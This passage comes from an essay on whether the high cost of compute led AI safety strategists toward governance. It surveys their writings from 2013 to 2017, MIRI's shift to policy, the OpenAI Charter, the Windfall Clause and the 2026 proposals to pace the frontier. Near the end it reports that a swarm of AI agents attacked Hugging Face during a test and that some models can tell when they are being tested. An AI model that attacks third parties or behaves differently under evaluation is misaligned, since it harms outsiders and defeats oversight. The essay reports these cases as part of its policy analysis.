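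The way 80,000 Hours matched people to jobs is a bigger problem for the compute explanation. Wiblin thought policy research almost never required top technical skills. The revised article suggests that anyone who could get into a top-ten computer science PhD consider technical safety work, and directs people with law or international relations degrees towards Washington. Two people with the same beliefs about compute would therefore have received different advice because of their degrees. The advisers may have given up on the small team before sending so many people into policy, but the guides do not mention this, and Wiblin's 2017 list of good places to work still included MIRI.

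The sorting was not strict, since Brundage considered a move from AI research into policy "particularly exciting" because so few people had made it. Governments continued to lack people with this background. *Position* (2024) argues that without enough technical tools and talent, regulators could introduce badly designed rules, such as compulsory registration of AI systems, that burden research and favour large established companies.

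From 2023 on, critics also objected to fellowships that placed people in government who shared a funder's views on AI. Such fellowships give a private donor sympathetic advisers in public offices, and the largest donor in this field had also funded OpenAI, a company those offices might regulate. Supporters can reply that Washington has long had similar fellowships, that officials wanted more expertise, and that fellows only advise. 80,000 Hours warned readers that misconduct in government by someone from a small community could damage everyone connected with it, and advised them to be honest. This advice did not address the critics' main complaint, which was about who pays for the fellows.

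### How many people

No count separates governance from technical work, so the size of the policy workforce is uncertain. Wiblin's figure of fewer than 100 people in 2017 covers all work on AI safety. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton estimated in August 2022 that about 300 people were working directly on the problem and that spending in 2020 was about $50 million. By February 2026, the charity's estimate was a few thousand people, given in Qureshi's *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*. The three estimates define the work differently, but the growth is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

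A count of everyone with "AI governance" in their job title would probably be too broad. Muehlhauser thought in 2020 that relatively few people in AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI, and Brundage had found much the same three years earlier. 80,000 Hours says in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* that it has helped over 1,000 people change careers, but that figure is self-reported and includes technical researchers.

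Interest in AI policy work has grown. One policy fellowship drew 3,700 applicants, more than twelve times the number of people Hilton counted in the whole field in 2022, though applying takes much less commitment than changing careers (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* links the growing interest in regulation to the releases of ChatGPT in late 2022 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon afterwards. Many of today's policy staff therefore probably arrived after the turn to governance, when they could see the political demand and the cost of the models.

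## What strategists believed about compute before and after they turned

By the time most of today's policy staff arrived, the largest models were clearly expensive. The strategists who turned to governance years earlier had much less evidence, and several of them wrote down what they believed. If the compute explanation is right, their writing from 2013 to 2017 should contain three claims: that advanced AI needs a great deal of hardware, that only a few organisations can therefore build it, and that this makes policy work promising.

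Eight texts by leading strategists provide a test, and four of them need an introduction. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) asked how much AI developers should publish. In November 2016, Paul Christiano wrote an essay on how to align AI built with existing methods. Dafoe gave his talk on AI grand strategy in 2017, and that December MIRI (2017) described its view of the strategic situation in a fundraising post.

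| Date | Author | Who might build advanced AI | Compute | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Any number of competing teams | Not in the model | Build trust, agree on aims, merge teams |
| July 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Anyone from a lone hacker to a large programme | AI research needs only a personal computer | Strategic analysis, collaboration, the common good principle |
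| May 2016 | Karnofsky | Rich laboratories, though a few breakthroughs may matter most | Evidence about when AI will arrive | Technical research and policy analysis |
| 2016 | Bostrom, on openness | A small group with a secret idea, or whoever has the hardware | One of two possible bottlenecks | Openness about safety and goals, pledges to collaborate |
| November 2016 | Christiano | Many developers, some of them careless | Perhaps enough, with data, to reach AGI without new ideas | Technical research, with coordination as a fallback |
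| 2017 | Dafoe | Leading companies and, increasingly, states | One of four drivers of progress | Research on races and on institutions to govern AI |
| 2017 | Brundage | Large companies, at least for the near future | Something hackers and their targets might compete over | Policy research and jobs in companies |
| December 2017 | MIRI | Anything from a start-up to a multinational project | Depends on how much capital AI needs | Technical research, in the hope that a careful project gets ahead |

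Six of the eight recommend work on policy or cooperation, and none of those six cites the cost of hardware as a reason. Nobody in the table combines the three claims.

Strategists may have believed things they did not publish. Dafoe told his audience that people had done a lot of strategic thinking that was not public yet, and MIRI admitted that it had not written up much of its own in detail. A private version of the compute argument could have circulated by 2017, but it could have influenced only the people who heard it. The turn to governance also included donors, job-seekers and academics outside that group, who relied on grant write-ups and career guides, and the argument was missing from those too.

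### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's paper is the hardest case, because it contains several pieces of the compute argument. He wrote it soon after the founding of OpenAI, which he called "recently announced", and published it in a journal in May 2017.

In the journal version, Bostrom considered what would happen if developers released all their code and methods at once. Developers would then have the same algorithms and differ mainly in computing power and data. He expected this to put more of them close to the front. A careful leader might then lose its lead if it spent six months building and testing safety measures after the rest of its system was ready. He also thought that having more rivals would make it harder for all of them to agree not to cut corners on safety.

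Bostrom believed that a small number of developers would be easier to coordinate. He also thought that governments could control computing power to some extent, and more easily than a secret algorithm. But he did not expect only a few firms to have the hardware. He described computing power as "fairly widely distributed", including internationally, and as something that money can buy. He thought a company or a small group was more likely to get far ahead by discovering a crucial algorithm than by acquiring most of the world's computers. If AI depended on hardware, he expected influence over it to spread among governments, elites and ordinary people, roughly in line with their existing wealth and power.

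Bostrom's view of hardware and the few-firms picture can both be true, because a company that can afford a training run its rivals can't may shut them out without having most of the world's computers. The difference between these two advantages was easy to overlook in early 2016, when DeepMind had trained each of AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs.

Secrecy gave him another reason to expect large organisations to dominate. If nobody publishes, each group has to make every discovery itself, and he expected a group's chance of winning to rise more than in proportion to its size. When everyone shares their results, the winner may be whoever adds the last idea to a common stock, so the chance rises roughly in proportion to size. For illustration, suppose one company employs 1,000 researchers and another 1,000 work in 100 groups of ten. If chances are proportional to size, the company has a 50% chance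 of winning. If they are proportional to the square of size, it has a 99% chance, because 1,000² is 1,000,000 and the small groups' total is 100 × 10² = 10,000. On this reasoning, a few large developers could dominate even if computers cost nothing.

Bostrom concluded that it was "currently unclear" whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck, whereas in 2014 he had written that AI research needed only a personal computer. The compute explanation requires a change in this direction, but Bostrom had already turned to governance. He had recommended strategic analysis in *Superintelligence*, and by July 2015 he had won the grant for a strategy centre. According to the project summary in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), the centre was to develop policies for "governments, industry leaders, and others" to adopt.

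Even later, Bostrom gave a reason for global cooperation that depends on technology being cheap. In the 2018 text of their chapter on policy, he and his colleagues worried that superintelligent machines might help someone invent a weapon that could destroy humanity and was easy and inexpensive to build. They thought preventing this could take extreme new forms of surveillance and agreement between countries. Such a danger is worse when the necessary equipment is common.

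### Dafoe's graph

Dafoe began his 2017 talk by arguing that people who want to prevent battle deaths should study great wars, even if another is unlikely. Small wars are much more common, but the two world wars account for most battle deaths. He then applied the same reasoning to extinction. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be about 10,000 trillion lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal. In a survey he and his colleagues had conducted, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly.

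Dafoe called hardware a big driver of progress, alongside algorithms, talent and data. As evidence, he used a graph of how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had drawn it in 2001, and Dafoe had added four recent points. He used the graph to argue about timing, and expected "big things" to happen in machine intelligence between the early 2020s and 2080.

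If anything, a graph like this is evidence against the few-firms picture, because more people can afford computing as it gets cheaper every year. OpenAI didn't publish its figures on the largest projects until the following year.

By Dafoe's count, AI companies made up five or six of the ten most valuable firms in the world. He thought countries without a Google or an Amazon would want one, and that governments might start to support national champions. In his account, then, the concentration of AI in a few firms draws in more governments, which gives a would-be regulator more parties to deal with.

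He based his case for governance on the conjecture that aligning an AI might not be very hard for developers who could test the finished system thoroughly, as drug companies test medicines, but almost impossible for developers who could not. If so, safety depends on whether competition leaves developers enough time to test. At the time, he saw the Partnership on AI, an industry body that had recently admitted non-profit groups, as the main venue for governance, and he expected governments to get more involved later.

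An audience member asked why people should not stop building AI if it was so dangerous. Dafoe pointed to benefits such as cures for disease and added that stopping progress was "politically infeasible". He did not discuss whether governments could slow progress by controlling hardware.

### Christiano and AI without new ideas

Of the eight, Christiano gave compute the largest role in building AGI. In November 2016 he thought there was a better than 10% chance that people would build AGI without any new idea about how intelligence works. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required people to understand thinking. If AGI could be built this way, he thought there was a significant chance it would happen within 10 to 20 years.

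He took this as a reason for technical research. If AGI was going to resemble existing systems, researchers could start work on aligning it immediately. He treated coordination as a fallback. If nobody could align such systems, people would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe, and strong evidence of this might persuade AI researchers to take coordination seriously.

Christiano was not optimistic about the fallback, because he thought any developer could gain an economic advantage by skimping on safety, and even a few who did so might quickly overtake an honest majority. He did not suggest that the price of computing would limit how many did. He had accepted the first claim in the compute argument, that hardware might matter more than ideas, but did not infer the other two claims from it.

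### MIRI in 2017

MIRI's staff knew many of the same people and arguments as Bostrom but stayed largely out of policy. The compute explanation can account for this if they did not believe that only a few firms could build AGI, and the evidence from 2017 suggests they did not. MIRI wrote that AGI might come from "anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large-scale multinational collaboration". Which of these was likely depended partly on how much capital the first systems needed, a question MIRI left open. Sutskever had changed his mind about hardware by then, but he had said so only in private.

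MIRI worked out what it hoped for by reasoning backwards from a good outcome:

- Humanity would need a stable period in which to think about its long-term future.
- Somebody would first have to end the immediate danger from AI and other technologies, most probably by using a limited AGI for a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
- That somebody would need a large enough lead over rivals to spend a lot of time on safety.
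- They would also need tight security, trustworthy leadership, enough resources and a strong commitment to alignment.

MIRI thought no existing project met all these conditions. The month before, Yudkowsky had written a longer document on them, which MIRI later published as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan, but *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI" and wanted to help the people who were. MIRI spent about $1.9 million in 2017, while OpenAI was considering up to $12 million for GPUs alone. By then MIRI no longer expected to build AI first, if it had ever fully expected to. It still hoped one careful project would get ahead, but did not say the project had to be small.

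MIRI's choice also has an explanation that doesn't involve project size. In an earlier fundraising appeal, MIRI was pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without methods more principled than those of present-day machine learning. An organisation that thinks the theory is missing, and that it is unusually good at theory, has a strong reason to keep doing research whatever hardware costs. When MIRI revised its view of the strategic landscape in 2017, it responded by planning to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers.

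### Why MIRI changed course

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and the organisation spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It shifted its priorities to policy and public communication in 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the change in January 2024.

The announcement gives two reasons for the change. MIRI wrote that "our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined", and that the "moderate success" of its communications had made it more hopeful about that approach. Policymakers and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be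 a global priority. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Three months later, MIRI repeated both reasons in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) and was more hopeful than before about agreements between governments to slow frontier AI for a very long time.

These reasons fit the recognition and political explanations far better than the compute explanation. Compute had at most an indirect influence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led some of MIRI's staff to find it more plausible that people could build dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. That was a large change for an organisation that had once expected a conceptual breakthrough to be decisive, but MIRI treated it as evidence that time was short. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median estimate was nine years to AGI.

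It wrote that, until recently, it had placed much more hope in technical work because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult to enforce. It did not argue that expensive training runs had made the builders easier to govern.

A dissenting footnote to the announcement argued that MIRI's real strength was research, which it should direct at government advisers and laboratories. A commenter predicted that the change would win MIRI little political influence and discourage people from technical work.

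### What MIRI asks governments to do

Although compute does little to explain why MIRI went into policy, it largely determined what MIRI proposed. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. Failing that, MIRI wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Governments could hardly enforce a moratorium or a shutdown if people could train dangerous systems on a personal computer.

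In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its governance team later compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and favoured building an off switch first, then using it for an internationally coordinated halt.

In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe uses of AI. The draft contains FLOP thresholds, which limit the amount of computation in a training run, and MIRI explained separately how it chose them. Such limits help only while dangerous systems need more computation than harmless ones and large amounts of computation are hard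 to hide. MIRI also had to answer the objection that countries would cheat by running secret projects. In another post, it noted that checking compliance is easier if inspectors know where AI chips are and how people use them.

MIRI still held this position in 2026. In May MIRI (2026) wrote that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), from June, mentions six new papers by the governance team and a planned debate at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence. In 2017 MIRI had hoped for one careful project with a lead, but it now wants nobody to build superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely.

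### People who went to the laboratories

Some people who believed that a few companies mattered most went into technical research rather than policy. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI to work on alignment, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He held his views on computation before he moved to a well-funded laboratory, as the compute explanation requires, but he moved there to do technical research.

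OpenAI's founders began with a fear that too few developers would control AI. Musk, whom Bostrom quotes in the openness paper, thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". His remedy was to create another developer that would share its work. In *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) also thought that many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI. In these discussions, a small number of developers was a problem to prevent. Two years later, Hwang argued that concentrated hardware could help regulators.

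Some laboratory jobs are governance jobs, as Brundage's and Clark's were. By November 2023 Dafoe was at Google DeepMind, where he helped write *Position: Levels of AGI*, which proposes a way to classify AI systems by capability and autonomy. A political scientist who thinks companies will make the important decisions may reasonably want to work inside one. Such moves fit the compute explanation only if that explanation covers any way of influencing AI developers, not just government regulation.

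### Starting the turn and shaping its content

With so few cases, nobody can estimate how much compute contributed to the turn to governance. MIRI differed from Open Philanthropy in its staff, research programme and opinion of deep learning, and any of these might have kept it out of policy. The people who joined laboratories had technical skills that most governance researchers lacked. But a single case can refute a general claim. Bostrom took up governance while he still thought a personal computer was enough for AI research, so the few-firms picture was not necessary for the turn. Christiano thought existing methods and a lot of computation might be enough for AGI but chose technical work, so believing that compute mattered was not sufficient.

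The most useful evidence for the compute explanation would be a document from 2014 to 2017 by a donor or researcher who concluded that hardware had put AI beyond a small group's reach and took up policy for that reason. None of the eight texts is such a document. Sutskever's email of June 2017 contains the reasoning about hardware, but he stayed at OpenAI to build AI.

Some strategists believed that only a few firms would have enough compute to build advanced AI. The dated texts count against the claim that this belief started the turn to governance, at least for the people who led it. There is much better evidence that the belief later shaped what governance work was about. Before 2018, the main proposals were trust between teams, promises to share the benefits, and research on how to avoid races. When Bostrom wrote about surveillance in 2014, he meant keeping track of researchers. By 2025,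 MIRI was proposing to count computing operations and locate chips.

Dafoe's work changed in the same direction. In his 2017 talk, he used hardware mainly to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. His August 2018 agenda also made control of compute a research question. But he was working on AI governance before Hwang's paper and OpenAI's figures came out.

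## What cooperation among a few laboratories was meant to achieve

Before 2018, strategists seldom gave the cost of hardware as a reason for governance, but several proposals for AI companies already assumed that there were few developers and that they knew one another. Between 2016 and 2020, companies and researchers came up with an industry forum, a pledge to stop competing with a rival and help it instead, restraint in publishing, and a contract for giving away enormous profits. The pledge requires a company to know who its rivals are, and most of these measures become harder to carry out as the number of developers grows. They also depend on whether companies can check what their rivals are doing and whether competition law allows such agreements.

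### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The companies wanted a place to discuss good practice and study the effects of AI on society, and they split the board seats equally between themselves and outsiders. In 2017, when there were few alternatives, Dafoe called it the main venue for governance.

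Five companies could set up the Partnership quickly because membership committed them to very little that an inspector could check. The limited commitments also helped them avoid trouble with competition law, since rivals can discuss safety practices but may break the law if they agree to hold back products. The drawback became clear in October 2020, when the digital rights group Access Now resigned, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes.

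### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a much bolder promise in its Charter of April 2018. It worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions, so it committed to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first and to start assisting it. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

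OpenAI's promise to stand aside was meant to give the leader more time. Suppose one laboratory is two months ahead of OpenAI and ten months ahead of everybody else. If OpenAI stands aside, the leader can spend up to ten months on safety without losing its place, instead of two. This helps only when very few projects are near the front. If eight other laboratories are also within three months of the leader, OpenAI's withdrawal gives the leader almost no extra time.

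OpenAI would also have to estimate a rival's chance of success within two years, while the rival had strong reasons to hide its progress, and then judge the rival's values. If two laboratories each believed they were ahead, or each doubted the other's caution, both would keep competing. An agreement to stop competing with the market leader might also draw scrutiny from competition authorities. The Charter left all of these issues to later negotiation.

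The Charter also said that OpenAI meant to be in front itself because policy work and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient", and that it expected to need substantial resources. Staff could therefore read the Charter either as a promise to yield to other laboratories or as a reason to race them.

No public record exists of OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it, together with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that gave the company good incentives. OpenAI gave up that cap when it restructured in October 2025. In April 2026 Euronews (2026) reported that the company's new principles no longer included the promise to step aside. Altman had written that month that the solution was to share the technology broadly, "for no one to have the ring", which is nearly the opposite of helping one careful project finish first. The original clause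 was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in late June, so the company had stopped repeating the promise without formally withdrawing it.

### GPT-2 and what to publish

The Charter also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released two intermediate sizes over the following months and the full model in November. OpenAI hoped other laboratories would also make it a norm to wait between building a model and releasing it, so that researchers could look for misuse.

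Withholding a model gains time only if few others can build it. In August 2019, Wired reported that two recent Brown University graduates had re-created GPT-2 using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. At that price, a norm of withholding models among the leading companies could not have delayed others much, although it would have had a better chance with the far more expensive models that followed.

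A company can easily see whether a rival has published something, so a norm of publishing less needs no inspectors. Companies that independently decide to publish less also face little risk under competition law. But secrecy makes everything else harder to verify. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of the technical report. It cited both competition and safety as reasons, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more.

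### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, tried to work out when companies would keep such norms. All three were at OpenAI. In their simplest model there are two companies, and each either cooperates, by spending an acceptable amount on safety, or defects. A company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it does better by cooperating when

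*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five conditions make this more likely:

- **High trust.** The company thinks the other will probably cooperate (*p* is high).
- **Shared upside.** Both gain a lot if both cooperate (*a* is high).
- **Low exposure.** A company that cooperates alone does not lose much (*b* is not too low).
- **Low advantage.** A company gains little by exploiting the other's caution (*c* is low).
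- **Shared downside.** Both do badly if both defect (*d* is low).

Some invented payoffs show how these conditions interact. If *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4, a company should cooperate when it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Raising *b* to 2, so that a company loses less by cooperating alone, lowers the threshold to one-half. If *c* is instead 12 and the other payoffs keep their original values, defecting brings a higher payoff whatever the rival does. A regulator could solve this by fining every defector 4, which would reduce *c* to 8 and *d* to 0. Cooperating would then have the higher expected payoff at any level of trust above zero.

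The number of companies also affects trust, though it is not one of the five conditions. Suppose that each rival is 90% likely to cooperate, independently of the others, and that one defector ruins the arrangement. Among four companies, each can be 73% sure that its three rivals will all cooperate, which is above the two-thirds threshold. Adding a fifth company lowers that figure to 66%, just below the threshold, so cooperation would fail.

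Askell and colleagues paid more attention to how closely matched the leading companies were. In their account, as in the 2013 race model, a few evenly matched companies could behave worse than one clear leader with many stragglers. They mentioned that a leading company might secure hardware before it became scarce. Scarcity here gives companies a reason to hurry, whereas in the compute explanation it makes AI developers easier to govern.

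They admitted that their model assumes each company knows exactly what the other is doing, which real companies do not. As one way to find out, they pointed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects its members' plants. It has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can punish offenders. On competition law, they argued that companies could agree to maintain their safety spending and still compete in research. That distinction matters for the 2026 proposals, which would limit the research itself.

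### Sharing a windfall

Bostrom suggested in 2014 that companies promise to share any profits above a very high ceiling. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues turned this idea into a draft contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2019), which they presented at a conference in early 2020. A company would sign while enormous profits were still unlikely. The amount it owed would depend on its profits as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) and would rise in steps, like an income tax.

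Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The payment works out as follows:

| Profit as a share of world product | Rate owed | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
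| 10% to 100% | 50% | none | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

Signing in 2019 would have cost far less than that, because the windfall was distant and improbable. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of such profits, annual payments starting in 2060 and continuing forever, and a discount rate of 10%. They put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their figure looks low, since ordinary discounting on those assumptions gives about $1.1 billion. Even that is small for a company that hopes to earn trillions. They thought American law would permit the promise for the same reason it permits stock options, which cost a company little when it grants them but may later be worth billions.

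The clause depends on concentration more directly than any other proposal of the period. If ten companies earned $500 billion each instead of one earning $5 trillion, each would owe 1% of $232 billion. Together they would pay $23.2 billion, less than a twentieth of what the single company would pay on the same total profit. Having few likely winners also makes it easier to collect the signatures that matter, though a company that refuses to sign could keep more money to invest.

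Profits are easier to check than safety because companies already have auditors. O'Keefe and colleagues still worried that a company that signed the contract would find loopholes, shift profits in its accounts or refuse to pay. Competition law seems a smaller obstacle, since a company can sign alone and the contract does not restrict what it produces.

O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing such profits might be better overall, but changing a tax requires a majority of legislators, while the contract needs only a few companies to sign. The contract could also send money abroad, which national taxes seldom do. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise presents the clause as a middle way, on the grounds that taxation may not be sufficient if a few laboratories monopolise the gains. No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed the clause.

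### Safety while in the lead

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members fund safety research and exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. The Forum is narrower than the Partnership on AI, and its membership is much closer to the set of companies that matter in the few-firms picture. The Forum does not limit what its members build. Sharing information about dangers is relatively safe under competition law and does not require any company to fall behind.

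From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The leading team in the race model behaves in much the same way. Anthropic's position is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a pledge that applies only when Anthropic can pause without losing much does little for safety in a close race. Outsiders also have to establish whether the safeguards are adequate and how far ahead Anthropic is.

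### The call to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026, employees were asking governments to solve the problem that the companies' own promises had failed to solve. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary, but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory.

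The signatories made the same argument as Askell and colleagues, but more bluntly. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories did not agree on a remedy. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the tools before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis.

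On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. He had two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his three steps:

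1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Unlike the Charter's promise, this does not require a company to stop competing, and it could provide the verification that earlier proposals lacked. If evaluators can confirm that one company is keeping an agreement, its competitors have more reason to keep it too.

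Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Amodei himself wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research protect companies only partly, so the firm advised them to involve the government and perhaps seek new legislation. Five companies can reach an agreement more easily than fifty, but if those five make up most of the market, their agreement looks more like a cartel.

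### Evaluators at their desks

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said OpenAI would also adopt the evaluators. The case for embedding them in the companies is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose well before any release, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them.

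Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as information about compute, was commercially sensitive. How much compute a company uses on a model is a trade secret, even if outsiders can see its data centres.

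CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, though it could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public. These terms may have been hard to win, since Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published.

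On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's six-person team would spend four months looking for signs that models might covertly work against their developers, while METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI could not suppress a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Apollo could publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo established it independently.

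Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator received only the access that a particular project needed, not the general access of an employee. He allowed that OpenAI might still build on this first phase. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026 and did not mention the pledge. Unlike nuclear plant operators, who do not choose their regulators, both companies also chose their own evaluators.

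### A limit that laboratories could measure

Developers who promise to slow down also need a way to measure progress. On 22 November Pachocki proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. He expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and wanted developers to agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

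The figures were immediately useful to outsiders. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, found that the score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, leaving rival companies little time to negotiate a limit and find a lawful way to adopt it.

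Perplexity has serious faults as a common limit, several of which Pachocki listed. Laboratories use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Some large gains, such as those from letting a model reason step by step before answering, do not affect perplexity at all. But a limit on perplexity would catch at least some of the progress that comes from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on FLOP would miss. A reader quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought much of the recent acceleration came from such efficiency.

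Hindustan Times covered the proposal the next day in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. No other laboratory had published matching figures by then, and the newspaper doubted that rivals and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap.

### Quick replies and weak promises

Defenders of company cooperation can point to how fast the leaders responded to one another in September. Altman and Musk backed Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that Demis Hassabis had also backed him by 14 September. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models and, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic within five weeks. Governments rarely move that fast, and an industry of several hundred developers could not have done so either.

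Companies can also influence each other without an agreement that lawyers would object to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of AI developers. He described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually became more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but objected that Anthropic has to stay near the front to use it, which encourages others to race too.

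Sceptics reply that people can agree with an essay without acting on it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists accepted limits on DNA research, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Commercial rivals seldom show the restraint that scientific rivals may, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but thought the industry should not regulate itself, least of all under a plan from the company that was winning. Even Musk, a supporter, thought research was unlikely to slow, though he said companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,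 Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

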